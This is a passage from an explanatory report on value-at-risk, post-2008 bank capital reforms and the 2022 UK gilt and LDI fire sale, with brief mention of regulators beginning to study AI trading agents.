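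The timing supports their doubts. Campbell, in *The risk of value-at-risk*, reports that the VaRs of major banks rose most sharply in the last quarter of 2008. Adrian and Shin's measure of unit VaR peaked only in June 2009, about six months after the implied volatility of the banks' shares did. The steepest fall in leverage had happened by the end of 2008. Banks may have been following unpublished internal measures that reacted faster, or something other than VaR may have forced them to sell.

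### Risk limits or lost funding

Lehman had fewer VaR breaches than expected in the table, but it went bankrupt in September 2008. VaR estimates what a bank might lose on its trades and doesn't cover the risk that lenders won't renew their loans. Bear Stearns and Lehman depended on short-term loans and ran out of cash when lenders stopped renewing them. A bank in that position has to sell assets regardless of its risk limits.

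Higher margins can have the same effect as a higher VaR. With equity of 10, a bank can own assets of 107 if lenders require a margin of 9.3% and 54 if they require 18.6%, the same amounts as in the first two rows of the table on the VaR rule. Since lenders usually base margins on VaR, the two explanations can predict the same sales.

In Adrian and Shin's model, a bank with too much debt would be tempted to gamble on bad assets, so its creditors cap its leverage. They lower the cap as markets become riskier, which keeps the bank's chance of failure constant, just as a VaR rule would. Evidence that leverage follows VaR therefore can't show whether a bank's risk managers or its lenders decided that it should sell. In their data, quarterly changes in leverage correlated at −0.33 with changes in unit VaR and at −0.52 with changes in the price of insurance against default. The stronger correlation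 with the price of default insurance fits the view that lenders' fears mattered more, though that price also rises when markets become riskier for everyone.

To separate the effect of VaR limits from that of funding pressure, researchers would need banks' daily positions and internal limits, and the terms and due dates of their borrowing. They could then compare trading desks within one bank, which share its funding but have their own limits. If VaR limits caused the selling, desks close to their limits should have sold more than desks further from them. If funding pressure caused it, banks with a lot of debt about to fall due should have sold more than banks with long-term debt, however close their desks were to their limits.

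What the banks sold or hedged would also help show whether they needed cash or were over their VaR limits. Selling government bonds raises cash but does little to reduce VaR, while buying a hedge against the most volatile assets can reduce VaR but raises no cash.

Historical simulation, which calculates VaR from past price changes, offers a further test of whether VaR causes banks to sell. If it does, a bank that uses one year of prices should sell sooner in a crisis than a bank that uses five, because its VaR will rise sooner. A bank's VaR can also drop overnight without any news, when a very bad day becomes too old to count. Lenders who don't use the same price history have no reason to change their terms that day, so if banks regularly bought more assets just afterwards, VaR would be the likely reason.

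## Rules on capital, ratings and bank models after 2008

Regulators acted before economists had settled whether risk limits or lost funding had made the banks sell. From 2009 the Basel Committee rewrote its rules on how much capital banks need. American and European lawmakers tried to reduce the role of credit ratings, and supervisors set standards for how banks check their own models. Nearly all of these changes aimed to make individual banks safer, and some of them made banks more alike.

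### Stressed VaR

Before the crisis, many banks' VaR models drew on calm price histories. In July 2009 the Basel Committee added stressed VaR, an estimate of what a bank's current positions could lose if markets behaved as they did during a year of severe stress, such as 2007–08. Leaving out a comparison with the previous day's figures, the requirement became

capital = k × average VaR + k × average stressed VaR

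with k at least 3. Suppose a bank's VaR is 10 and its stressed VaR is 25. The old rule required capital of 30, and the new one requires 105. If VaR then doubles and stays there, the old requirement rises to 60 and the new one to 135. The bank starts out much stronger, and its requirement grows by 29% instead of 100%. But it still has to find an extra 30 in the middle of a crisis.

The multiplier adds to the problem, because k rises towards 4 as a bank's losses exceed its VaR more often. When the pandemic hit markets in March 2020, many banks had a year's worth of breaches within weeks. This was the rule's first severe test, and it was still procyclical enough that supervisors relaxed it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, let them offset the rise in capital requirements from these breaches, and the European Central Bank temporarily lowered part of the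 multiplier.

### From VaR to expected shortfall

VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond it are. Suppose two trading desks each have 200 days of results. The five largest losses were 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8 at one desk, and 50, 11, 10, 9 and 8 at the other. Both desks have a 99% VaR of about 11, the second-largest loss.

Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond the VaR point. The Basel Committee's newer market-risk rules, completed in 2019, use the worst 2.5% of days. In this example, those are the worst five days, so expected shortfall is 10 for one desk and 17.6 for the other. The measure makes it harder to hide a position that usually earns a little but very occasionally loses a lot.

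Replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall does almost nothing by itself to reduce forced selling. If returns follow a bell curve, the two measures are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so a limit based on either would require nearly the same sales when volatility doubles. The requirement that banks calibrate expected shortfall to a period of stress is more important. The table compares two banks, each with equity of 10, when volatility doubles from 4% to 8% and assets lose 2% of their value.

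| Limit | Largest assets beforehand | Largest assets afterwards | Required sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at current volatility | 107 | 42 | 63 |
| Expected shortfall at a fixed volatility of 8% | 53 | 48 | 5 |

The second bank is half the size of the first in good times and sells very little in a crisis. This benefit depends on the next crisis being no worse than the one used for calibration. It also applies only to regulatory capital, and a bank can still use ordinary VaR to set its traders' daily limits.

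The new rules also vary the time assumed for selling a position by type of asset, from 10 days for the shares of large companies to as many as 120 for complex credit products. The old rules assumed 10 days for everything. But the new periods don't depend on how many other firms hold the same position. A crowded portfolio of large companies' shares therefore gets the shortest period, even though crowding made the quantitative funds' portfolios so expensive to exit in August 2007.

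### The leverage ratio and the output floor

Under most capital rules, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a risk weight and must have capital equal to a percentage of the total. If a AAA tranche has a risk weight of 20% and the requirement is 8%, the bank needs capital equal to 1.6% of the tranche's value, which permits leverage of 62.5 to 1. If the rating is too high, every bank that relied on it has too little capital.

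The Basel leverage ratio ignores risk weights and requires a bank to hold capital of at least 3% of its total exposures, including some off its balance sheet. This caps leverage at about 33. Banks cannot use their own models to lower the requirement, and it does not tighten merely because volatility has risen. A bank at the limit must still sell after a loss, like the fund in the first section that kept its leverage at 10.

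The drawback is that a government bond needs as much capital as a risky loan. This gives banks close to the limit a reason to choose riskier assets and to deal less in government bonds. In April 2020, after turmoil in the Treasury market, the Federal Reserve excluded Treasuries and banks' deposits at the Fed from the calculation for a year. American regulators have since lowered the additional leverage requirement for the largest banks. The change took effect on 1 April 2026, according to Markets Media's *U.S. Agencies Issue Final Rule to Modify Regulatory Capital*.

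The output floor, which the Basel Committee adopted in 2017, limits how much a bank can save by using its own models:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of the bank's own figure and 72.5% × the standard formula's figure

If the standard formula gives 100 and the bank's own models give 50, the floor requires the bank to use 72.5. Once the floor applies, the bank cannot lower its required capital by making its models more lenient or more accurate, and the standard formula determines which assets are cheapest to hold.

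### One formula for every bank

The Committee had reason to distrust banks' own figures. In January 2013 it published the results of a test in which 15 large banks assessed the same hypothetical trading portfolios. The capital required for one diversified portfolio ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million, partly because supervisors had imposed different multipliers. Later that year, a study of 32 banks' loan books found that differences in modelling could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), which sets out Britain's final rules, cites the Committee's concern about a "worrying degree of variability" as one reason for them.

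Variety among banks' models can be useful, though, because unrelated errors cancel out. If 20 banks' errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, their average error has a variance of 0.24. Giving all the banks one formula of equal accuracy raises this to 1. If their models were already so similar that the correlation was 0.8, the variance would rise only from 0.81 to 1. Standardisation therefore adds little to the variance of the average error when banks have already copied each other.

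Having banks use different models helps less if the models' errors lean the same way, because averaging over more banks doesn't remove a bias they all share. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans and found that banks using their own models systematically under-reported risk, especially the banks with the most to gain.

A standard formula can also include a safeguard that banks would not choose for themselves. In the Basel formula for market risk, regulators set the correlations, and banks repeat the calculation using lower and higher correlations and take the largest result. For a convergence trade with equally risky halves of 10 each, the capital charge before other adjustments is √(200 × (1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the halves. The charge is 3.2 at a prescribed correlation of 0.95 and 4.5 at the lower correlation of 0.90. A fall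 to 0.80, as happened with some corporate bonds in 1998, would give 6.3, so the safeguard would have covered only part of Long-Term Capital Management's error.

The serious disadvantage of a single capital formula is that every bank can find the same flaw in it. The designers of CDOs looked for loans whose risk the rating agencies' software underestimated. Banks can do the same with a formula that applies to all of them, and they are likely to crowd into the assets for which it requires too little capital.

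The Basel exercises compared the size of banks' estimates, so they do not show how much diversity a single formula would destroy. Two banks with VaRs of 13 and 34 disagree widely, but if both figures double on the same day, both banks may have to sell that day. Forced selling depends more on whether banks' VaRs rise together than on how far apart they are. The VaRs of the five US banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied rose together during the crisis.

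### Adoption by late 2026

Seventeen years after the first reforms, the newer ones are only partly in force.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed VaR | In force since 2013 | In force since 2011 | In force since 2011 |
| Expected shortfall | Proposed in March 2026 | Due in 2028 | Due in 2027, with capital relief until the end of 2029 |
| Limits on banks' own models | Proposed removal of models for credit and operational risk | Output floor due in 2027 | Output floor since 2025, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |
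| Leverage ratio | In force, eased in 2026 | In force | In force |

American regulators published a new proposal after a backlash against their 2023 version. The full package would apply to the largest banks, and the market-risk rules to any bank that trades enough, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). The proposal would replace VaR with expected shortfall, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*. According to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), it would also remove internal models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from events such as fraud or computer failures). For market risk, banks would use the standard formula by default. They could use their own models only with approval, which would depend on how well the models worked for each trading desk (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame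 Evolution*, 2026).

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Fed to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The vote was scheduled for 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

Most of Britain's Basel 3.1 rules start on 1 January 2027, and those for internal market-risk models start a year later. The PRA has proposed giving banks three years instead of one before a test of these models affects their capital, according to Traders Union's *PRA consults on Basel 3.1 market risk model changes in UK*. The test compares the profits and losses implied by a desk's risk model with those from the bank's full valuation of the same positions.

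The EU postponed the Basel market-risk rules for two years so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage, but it has applied the other Basel standards since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* sets out three more years of relief, starting in January 2027. According to AFME (2026), a lobby group for banks, this relief offsets any rise in market-risk capital, so European banks will measure risk differently before they have to hold more capital for it.

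### Removing ratings from the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to review its rules, remove references to credit ratings and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. This took much longer than Congress intended, and the SEC did not remove ratings from one of its trading rules until 2023.

Bank regulators replaced the agencies' definition of investment grade with a bank's own judgement that a borrower can meet its commitments. For securities made from pools of loans, they introduced a formula based mainly on how much capital the loans themselves would need, how many are seriously overdue, and which losses the tranche absorbs. For example, a senior tranche might lose money only after losses exceed 20% of the pool, and the loans might need capital of 8%. The tranche's risk weight is then 20%, the minimum, if no loans are seriously overdue, but rises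 to 83% if a fifth of them are. If the pool consists of tranches of other securities, as in a CDO-squared, the weight is 69% even with nothing overdue.

The formula corrects the worst feature of the old ratings, treating a CDO-squared much like an ordinary security. Banks also can't seek a more favourable result elsewhere. But the formula reacts only after borrowers have stopped paying, and because all American banks use it, they still depend on a shared judgement.

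Replacing ratings doesn't necessarily make rules stricter. After the crisis, the state regulators who oversee American insurers replaced ratings of mortgage securities with loss estimates from two investment firms, PIMCO and BlackRock, although Section 939A does not bind them. The economists Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found no bias in the estimates. But because of how the regulators had designed the new system, by 2012 insurers needed only about a fifth as much capital for these securities as the old one would have required.

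Europe was more cautious. A 2013 EU regulation told financial institutions not to rely solely or mechanically on ratings, and asked the Commission to remove references to them from EU law by 2020 if it could find alternatives. Ratings still help determine how much capital banks must hold in the EU and Britain. Under the PRA's 2026 rules, banks nominate the agencies whose ratings they will use to set risk weights.

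Investors did not stop using ratings either. Ramin Baghai, Becker and Stefan Pitschner studied the investment rules of American bond funds and found that references to ratings remained widespread in the decade after the reform. The Federal Reserve also relied on ratings in 2020, when it generally limited its emergency purchases of corporate bonds to companies that had been investment grade on 22 March. Section 939A could remove a legal reason to sell after a downgrade, but a fund that has promised its clients it will hold only investment-grade bonds still has to sell.

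The three large agencies also remained dominant. By the SEC's count, they issued about 97% of outstanding ratings around 2010 and about 95% a decade later. Those figures include a vast number of government bonds, but in structured products, smaller agencies such as KBRA and DBRS Morningstar won much more business. It is doubtful that this made ratings more independent, since an issuer with more agencies to choose from can also shop more easily for a favorable rating.

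### Validating models one bank at a time

In April 2011 American regulators issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, meaning the harm that can follow from relying on a wrong or misused model. Its central idea was "effective challenge": people with enough expertise, independence and authority should examine a model critically and be able to have it changed. Validation, the formal part of this work, has three components:

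- **Conceptual soundness:** validators examine the theory, assumptions and data, and may compare the results with those of other models.
- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare predictions with what happened, for example by counting how often losses exceeded VaR.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** they check whether the model still works as markets, products and clients change.

Validation can miss errors even in the model being checked. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase approved a new VaR model for a London unit that traded credit derivatives. The model roughly halved the unit's reported risk, and the bank later found that one of the spreadsheets behind it divided by a sum instead of an average. The unit lost about $6.2 billion that year.

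A competent validator would have caught that error, but could not have seen how many other banks held similar positions, because validators work for one bank or its consultants and have no access to competitors' models and portfolios. Backtests also help little with a crowded trade, because prices from before it became crowded do not show what happens when everyone leaves. The comparison with other models may even encourage conformity, since validators will usually be reassured when a model agrees with the industry standard. Traders had a similar reason to keep using the Gaussian copula.

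On 17 April 2026 regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the main principles but is aimed chiefly at banks with more than $30 billion of assets and leaves them more discretion. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. Regulators also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 guide to credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

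The new guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text and other content, but covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI. A footnote calls the excluded systems "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves their controls to each bank's general risk management. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about such models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

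Under the guidance, banks should consider what would happen if several of their models depended on the same assumptions, data or methods. This is the right question for detecting a shared error, but the guidance applies it only to models within one bank. If ten banks buy the same model from a vendor, each is expected to validate it separately.

In Britain, the PRA published its model risk principles, SS1/23, in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do about a model's weaknesses. Unlike the new American guidance, they do not exclude generative AI. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, describes them as neutral about technology but written with AI in mind, and says the Bank of England intends to build on them. The Bank is separately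 studying whether AI trading agents might herd.

### Attempts to compare banks

The Federal Reserve worried about banks' models becoming too similar. It runs annual stress tests, in which it uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. In 2013 its chairman, Ben Bernanke, warned against a "model monoculture" that could be vulnerable to a single common failure. The Fed later gave this as a reason for not publishing its models in full, since banks might copy them instead of developing their own.

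The Fed has since invited comment on its stress-test models and proposed disclosing them regularly (Federal Reserve, 2025). Its board approved the reforms in September 2026 by six votes to one. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will now seek comment on its models and scenarios every year and average each bank's results over two years. Disclosure lets outsiders find mistakes in the models, but it also makes the models easier to copy. Risk.net's *DFAST monoculture is its own test* warns that banks now publish too little about their own stress tests for outsiders to monitor such copying.

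EU law requires supervisors to assess banks' internal models every year, and the European Banking Authority supplies benchmarks for comparing banks, as A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Amends Implementing Technical Standards* explains. The exercise is meant to find banks whose estimates are out of line, so it flags disagreement rather than similarity. Supervisors could use the same method to measure similarity by running one portfolio through every bank's model on successive days of a crisis and checking whether the estimates rose together.

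Supervisors are collecting less data to compare banks' internal models. A&O Shearman's *Amending draft EU ITS on benchmarking of internal models* (2025) reports that the European Banking Authority proposed limiting the market-risk data for 2026 to results from the standard formula. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on low impact amendments to its rules and policy material* (2025) reports that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has no plans to restart its own benchmarking and is deleting the relevant part of its rulebook.

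None of these reforms limits how many banks may use the same model or hold the same position. The Bank of England came closest to measuring the consequences in an exercise it completed in 2024. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same market shock, worked out the combined effect of their answers, and asked them again. Some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make. Checking each firm's model separately would not have revealed this. The exercise was exploratory, and its results did not change any firm's capital requirement.

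## UK pension funds and the gilt market in September 2022

The capital rules that regulators wrote after 2008 applied to banks, but the forced sellers in September 2022 were British pension funds. They were selling UK government bonds, which are normally among the country's safest assets. Within days the Bank of England had to start buying these bonds to stop falling prices from forcing more sales. The pension funds had to sell even though, as a group, they were becoming better able to pay their pensions.

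### Why pension funds hedge interest rates

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement, usually linked to inflation. To value a promise that is decades away, the scheme works out how much it would need to invest today at current interest rates. Pinter (2023), in *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, gives the example of a promise to pay £100 in today's money in 40 years. With inflation at 2% and an interest rate of 3%,

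value today = £100 × (1.02 ÷ 1.03)⁴⁰ ≈ £68

The value rises to £82 if the interest rate falls to 2.5%, and falls to £46 if the rate rises to 4%. A small change in rates can therefore open or close a large deficit.

UK government bonds, known as gilts, are a hedge because their prices also rise when interest rates fall. When the yield on a 20-year gilt rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 20%. Index-linked gilts match pensions best because their payments rise with inflation.

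A pension scheme with enough money could buy gilts and hold them. But more than 40% of schemes were in deficit in August 2021, and more than 20% a year later, according to a letter to Parliament from the Bank of England's deputy governor (Cunliffe, 2022). Schemes in deficit wanted shares and other assets that might earn enough to close the gap, as well as protection against falling interest rates. Liability-driven investment (LDI) offered both by using borrowed money and derivatives to match the interest-rate sensitivity of future pensions.

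An LDI fund buys gilts with a pension scheme's money, then borrows against them to buy more. It usually borrows through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which it gives a bank gilts in return for cash and agrees to buy them back later for slightly more. If the gilts lose value in the meantime, the fund faces a margin call. The fund can also get similar exposure from an interest-rate swap in which it receives the fixed rate. Swaps were once more common, but by 2022 repo was cheaper.

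*Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues, 2023) reports that pension and LDI funds owed £205 billion through gilt repo on 22 September 2022, about 60% of all such borrowing by non-banks. Index-linked gilts secured more than 70% of the funds' borrowing. The funds therefore held similar positions in a fairly small market and financed them in the same way.

### The collateral spiral

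The table shows an LDI fund that starts with equity of 1 and leverage of 3. The second rise in yields, a quarter of a point, is the assumed effect of many funds selling at once.

| Step | Gilts | Debt | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Yields rise 1 point, and gilts lose 20% | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 6 |
| The fund sells 1.2 and repays debt | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Everyone's sales raise yields 0.25 points, and gilts lose 5% | 1.14 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 3.35 |
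| The fund sells 0.12 and repays debt | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 3 |

A one-point rise in yields forces the fund to sell half its gilts. This is the selling loop described in the first section, now in government bonds. The fund has to sell after prices fall, much as portfolio insurers did in 1987.

The fund can instead ask its pension scheme for 0.4 in cash and use it to repay debt. This would return its leverage to 3 without any gilt sales. But if other funds' sales lower gilt prices by 5% while it waits for the money, its equity drops to 0.28 and its leverage rises above 8.

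Leverage of 3 was above average for an LDI fund. *Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) puts the average at 1.9 at the start of September, just under 2.4 before the crisis broke, and 2.8 at its peak. Individual funds varied widely.

The scheme itself can gain from the same rise in yields. Suppose it owes pensions worth 100 and has assets of 80, with 20 in an LDI fund at leverage of 3 and 60 in shares. Yields rise by one point. If the pensions are as sensitive to yields as the gilts are, their value falls to 80. The stake in the LDI fund falls to 8, and the shares, if they hold their value, are still worth 60. The deficit shrinks from 20 to 12, but the LDI fund urgently needs 8 in cash. *LASH risk and Interest Rates* (Alfaro, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of risk, in which a hedge requires cash just when the institution's solvency improves.

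### Why pooled funds were the slowest to raise cash

Large schemes had their own LDI portfolios. Smaller ones invested in pooled funds, each typically shared by more than 20 schemes. Pooled funds made up only 10–15% of the LDI market, or about £200 billion, according to *Risks from leverage* (Breeden, 2022).

When a pooled fund needed cash, it had to ask each scheme separately. A scheme's trustees might have to approve the payment and then sell assets to raise the money, and funds typically allowed a week or two for this. Each scheme also had a reason not to pay, because its payment would help rescue the fund for every investor, while a scheme that paid nothing could lose no more than it had already invested.

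Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*, illustrate the problem with a pension scheme that has £100 and puts £30 into an LDI fund. The fund borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. A 20% fall in gilt prices wipes out the £30. The scheme still has £70, but the fund's lenders have no claim on it, so it helps only if the trustees transfer it in time. If the scheme had instead bought the same gilts itself, using its £100 and a £50 loan, the lender would still have had £120 of gilts to cover the loan after the fall. UK life insurers, which kept such debts on their own balance sheets, came under much less stress.

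Funds and regulators had also prepared for too small a shock. In 2018 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee assessed whether big pension schemes could meet margin calls on their derivatives if rates suddenly rose by up to one percentage point. Cunliffe wrote that other tests assumed the same maximum. That maximum must have looked cautious, since the largest one-day rise in 30-year gilt yields since 2000 had been 0.29 points.

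### 23 September to 14 October 2022

On Thursday 22 September, the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 2.25% and confirmed it would start selling gilts it had bought in earlier years. Long-term gilt yields rose about 0.2 percentage points. On Friday the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts in what became known as the mini-budget. The government's planned gilt sales for the year rose from £131.5 billion to £193.9 billion, according to the research institute NIESR (2024). Long-term yields rose another 0.3 points, and the pound fell about 4% against the dollar.

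On Monday 26 September, 30-year gilt yields rose by 0.5 percentage points. LDI managers warned the Bank that they might soon have to sell large quantities of gilts. Taken at face value, their warnings implied sales of at least £50 billion, in a market where about £12 billion of long-term gilts traded each day. On Tuesday yields fell by 0.2 percentage points in the morning, then rose by 0.67 percentage points by the evening. Several managers told the Bank that at those yields many funds would probably owe more than their assets were worth, and would have to start winding up the next morning. Their lenders could then have seized and sold the funds' gilts too.

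Late on Wednesday morning, the Bank announced that it would buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day until 14 October. Yields on 30-year gilts fell by more than one percentage point that day. They had risen by 1.3 percentage points over the previous three trading days, about three times the largest earlier three-day move, according to *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023).

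The Bank would rather have lent to the funds than bought gilts, because a loan ends by itself and the borrower keeps the risk of owning the asset. But the funds needed to reduce their debt, and a loan would have added to it. To avoid supporting prices more than necessary, the Bank bought only at relatively distressed prices. In its first six auctions it accepted £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion of gilts that sellers offered.

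A second wave of selling came in the week of 10 October, when many LDI managers learned how much cash their clients would provide. Much of what they still had to sell was index-linked gilts, which the Bank was not yet buying. Yields on 30-year index-linked gilts rose by 0.63 points on the Monday, according to a second letter from Cunliffe (2022). The Bank doubled its daily purchase limit to £10 billion that day and added index-linked gilts on Tuesday.

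The Bank of England still stopped buying gilts on Friday 14 October, as it had said it would. Pinter and his co-authors think the fixed end date was useful because it gave pension schemes a reason to pay promptly and could draw in private buyers. The same day, the prime minister, Liz Truss, replaced Kwarteng and cancelled a planned cut in corporation tax.

The Bank of England bought £12.1 billion of ordinary gilts and £7.2 billion of index-linked ones, far less than the £65 billion it had originally offered to buy. It had resold all of them by 12 January 2023. *Stable gilts and stable prices* (Bandera and Stevens, 2024) found that the purchases steadied the market without materially loosening monetary policy at a time when inflation was above 10%.

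### Small sales and a large backlog

Henning and colleagues estimate that LDI and pension funds faced at least £66 billion of margin calls between the mini-budget and the Bank's announcement, about 80% of it on repo. But the funds sold only about £6 billion of gilts, net, over that period. They sold another £37 billion during the Bank's intervention.

Sales of £6 billion equal half a normal day's trading in long-dated gilts. The square-root law from the first section, which researchers measured on shares, would predict a price change of about 0.6 times a typical day's move. The actual fall was many times larger. Some of it was a response to the mini-budget, and some probably happened because traders expected more sales. As in 1987, they could tell that the sellers had much more to sell. Some LDI funds had already tried to sell gilts and found no buyer.

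Hedge funds had the money to buy gilts, and many had made large profits in September by betting that prices would fall. Trading records suggest that some of them waited for prices to reach the bottom before buying. Dealers charged more to trade, even with small investors who had no connection to LDI.

### How much of the fall came from forced sales

Pinter combined records of nearly all trades in gilts, gilt repo and sterling swaps from 30 August to 28 October 2022. LDI managers, pension funds and insurers sold a net total of more than £36 billion of gilts between 23 September and 14 October. Three firms made over 70% of the group's sales to the main dealers. Among the sellers, a firm that had borrowed 1% more against index-linked gilts before the crisis typically sold about 0.5% more gilts during it. Exposure to interest-rate swaps had no clear effect on sales once Pinter took repo borrowing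 into account.

These figures connect the sales to borrowing, but the effect of the sales on prices is harder to measure because the mini-budget lowered gilt prices at the same time. *Fire sales of safe assets* separates the two effects by comparing gilts with similar maturities in the same hour of the same day. News about the government's finances should affect two such gilts about equally, so if LDI funds own much more of one and its price falls further, their selling is the likely reason. The funds owned about 43% of the gilts in the third they held most heavily and 3% of those in the third they held least.

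Before the mini-budget, the prices of heavily held gilts moved in line with those of other gilts. Afterwards they fell further than the others, by an average of 3.3% in the first two weeks and 6.3% in the third. The most cautious estimate of the peak gap is 6.9%, or 9.3% for gilts held by pooled funds in particular. The gap had closed by the end of October, as one would expect after a fire sale.

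Pinter and colleagues calculate from this that LDI sales caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices. The true share could be higher, because comparing gilts with one another misses any effect common to all of them. The evidence for a fire sale is very good, but the estimate of one half is less certain. Pinter and colleagues describe it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the gap was widest in the week of 10 October, whereas yields had risen fastest in the first three trading days of the crisis.

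### The mini-budget or the leverage

City A.M.'s *Mini budget market turmoil partly triggered BoE emergency intervention, dep governor says* reports that Truss and Kwarteng blamed global financial conditions for the market turmoil. Cunliffe pointed out that American and eurozone interest rates had risen much less. By 17 October, when the new chancellor had reversed much of the mini-budget, 30-year yields had risen from their 22 September levels by 0.60 percentage points in Britain, 0.42 in Germany and 0.35 in the United States. Global conditions could therefore explain much of Britain's remaining rise, but not the earlier jump of 1.3 points in three trading days.

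The strongest evidence for blaming LDI funds is that yields fell by more than a percentage point on 28 September, although the government had not changed its plans. But the Bank of England's offer that day to buy up to £65 billion of gilts would probably have lowered yields even in a healthy market.

The mini-budget and pension funds' leverage can both be responsible for the fall in gilt prices, because the leverage multiplied the effect of the mini-budget. Suppose the mini-budget alone would have lowered prices by 10%, and forced selling doubled the fall to 20%. The mini-budget was then necessary for all of that week's fall and the leverage for half of it, so their shares of the blame add up to more than 100%.

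Officials and researchers also disagree about why the LDI funds were so fragile. Breeden, then an executive director at the Bank, called poorly managed leverage the root cause. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker doubt that there was too much leverage overall, because LDI funds' debts were at most 15–20% of the combined assets of the funds and their pension schemes. They blame the barrier between fund and scheme. If they are right, faster transfers of cash would help more than limits on borrowing. In the earlier table, a fund that could get 0.4 from its scheme the same afternoon would not have had to sell anything.

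### Larger buffers and a new lender

In March 2023 the Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, on top of a reserve for everyday movements. Breeden explains in *The building blocks of resilience* that the committee does not regulate pension schemes or LDI funds, so it had to direct its recommendation to The Pensions Regulator.

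If gilts lose 20% of their price for each percentage point that yields rise, a rise of 2.5 points would halve their price, and a fund with no other collateral could withstand it only with leverage of 2 or less. That rule of thumb exaggerates the loss from such a large move, so the real limit is somewhat higher. Funds would probably start selling well before their buffers ran out, as Cunliffe noted in October 2022. A common minimum buffer could lead many of them to start selling at about the same yield, though they would have far more time to raise cash.

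Pension schemes also have to raise that cash, and in 2022 pension and LDI funds sold about £10 billion of corporate bonds as well as their gilts. The system-wide exercise that the Bank completed in 2024 suggested that such sales could themselves cause problems. In the exercise, pension funds sold corporate bonds to raise money for their LDI funds while banks were unwilling to take on more risk, and the Bank warned of "a jump to illiquidity" in that market, according to Robinson's *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook*. A second exercise, on private lending and private equity, is due to finish in the first half of 2027.

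The Bank has also created a facility to lend directly to insurers, pension funds and LDI funds against gilts. It opened for applications in January 2025, and the Bank will activate it only in a severe crisis. A loan to an LDI fund that already has too much debt would help as little as in 2022. A loan to the pension scheme could work better, because the scheme could pay the cash into its LDI fund and take its time selling other assets to repay the Bank.

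### Gilts under stress in 2026

By then the main borrowers in the gilt market were changing. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that hedge funds' borrowing through gilt repo reached a record of nearly £100 billion in November 2025, and that a few mostly American-managed firms accounted for most of it. Hedge funds cannot use the new facility.

The first serious test came in spring 2026, when war in the Middle East raised energy prices and bond yields. Hedge funds cut their gilt repo borrowing by about 40% by mid-April. According to the July issue of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts as pension funds and insurers had sold in 2022 before the Bank stepped in. The sales amplified some of the moves in yields, but the market kept working. The selling was spread over a month instead of a week, and asset managers, insurers and pension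 funds were willing to buy.

LDI funds held up well, which the Bank attributes partly to their larger buffers. But the shock was much milder than in 2022. Between 27 February and 9 March, non-banks faced margin calls of about £0.4 billion on interest-rate derivatives, compared with about £13 billion in the 2022 crisis. Higher expected inflation also produced gains on pension funds' inflation swaps, and pension and LDI funds had reduced their exposures.

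In autumn 2026, the pressure was greatest in France, where political and fiscal uncertainty drove up government bond yields. The November issue of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) links part of the rise to hedge funds reducing their leverage. This conclusion is based on market intelligence, which is weaker evidence than the trade-by-trade records from 2022. The hedge funds with the most leverage in gilts also borrow heavily against other countries' government bonds, so losses on French bonds could have forced them to sell gilts, but little of the stress spread to Britain. Gilt and gilt repo markets functioned well, and the gap between buying and selling prices for gilts stayed within its historical range.

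## How regulators came to compare AI with these crises

Since the gilt crisis of 2022, the Bank of England has become one of the most active official bodies studying whether AI could set off similar selling. The comparison between AI and past crises began earlier, in universities.

### Similar models and faster crises

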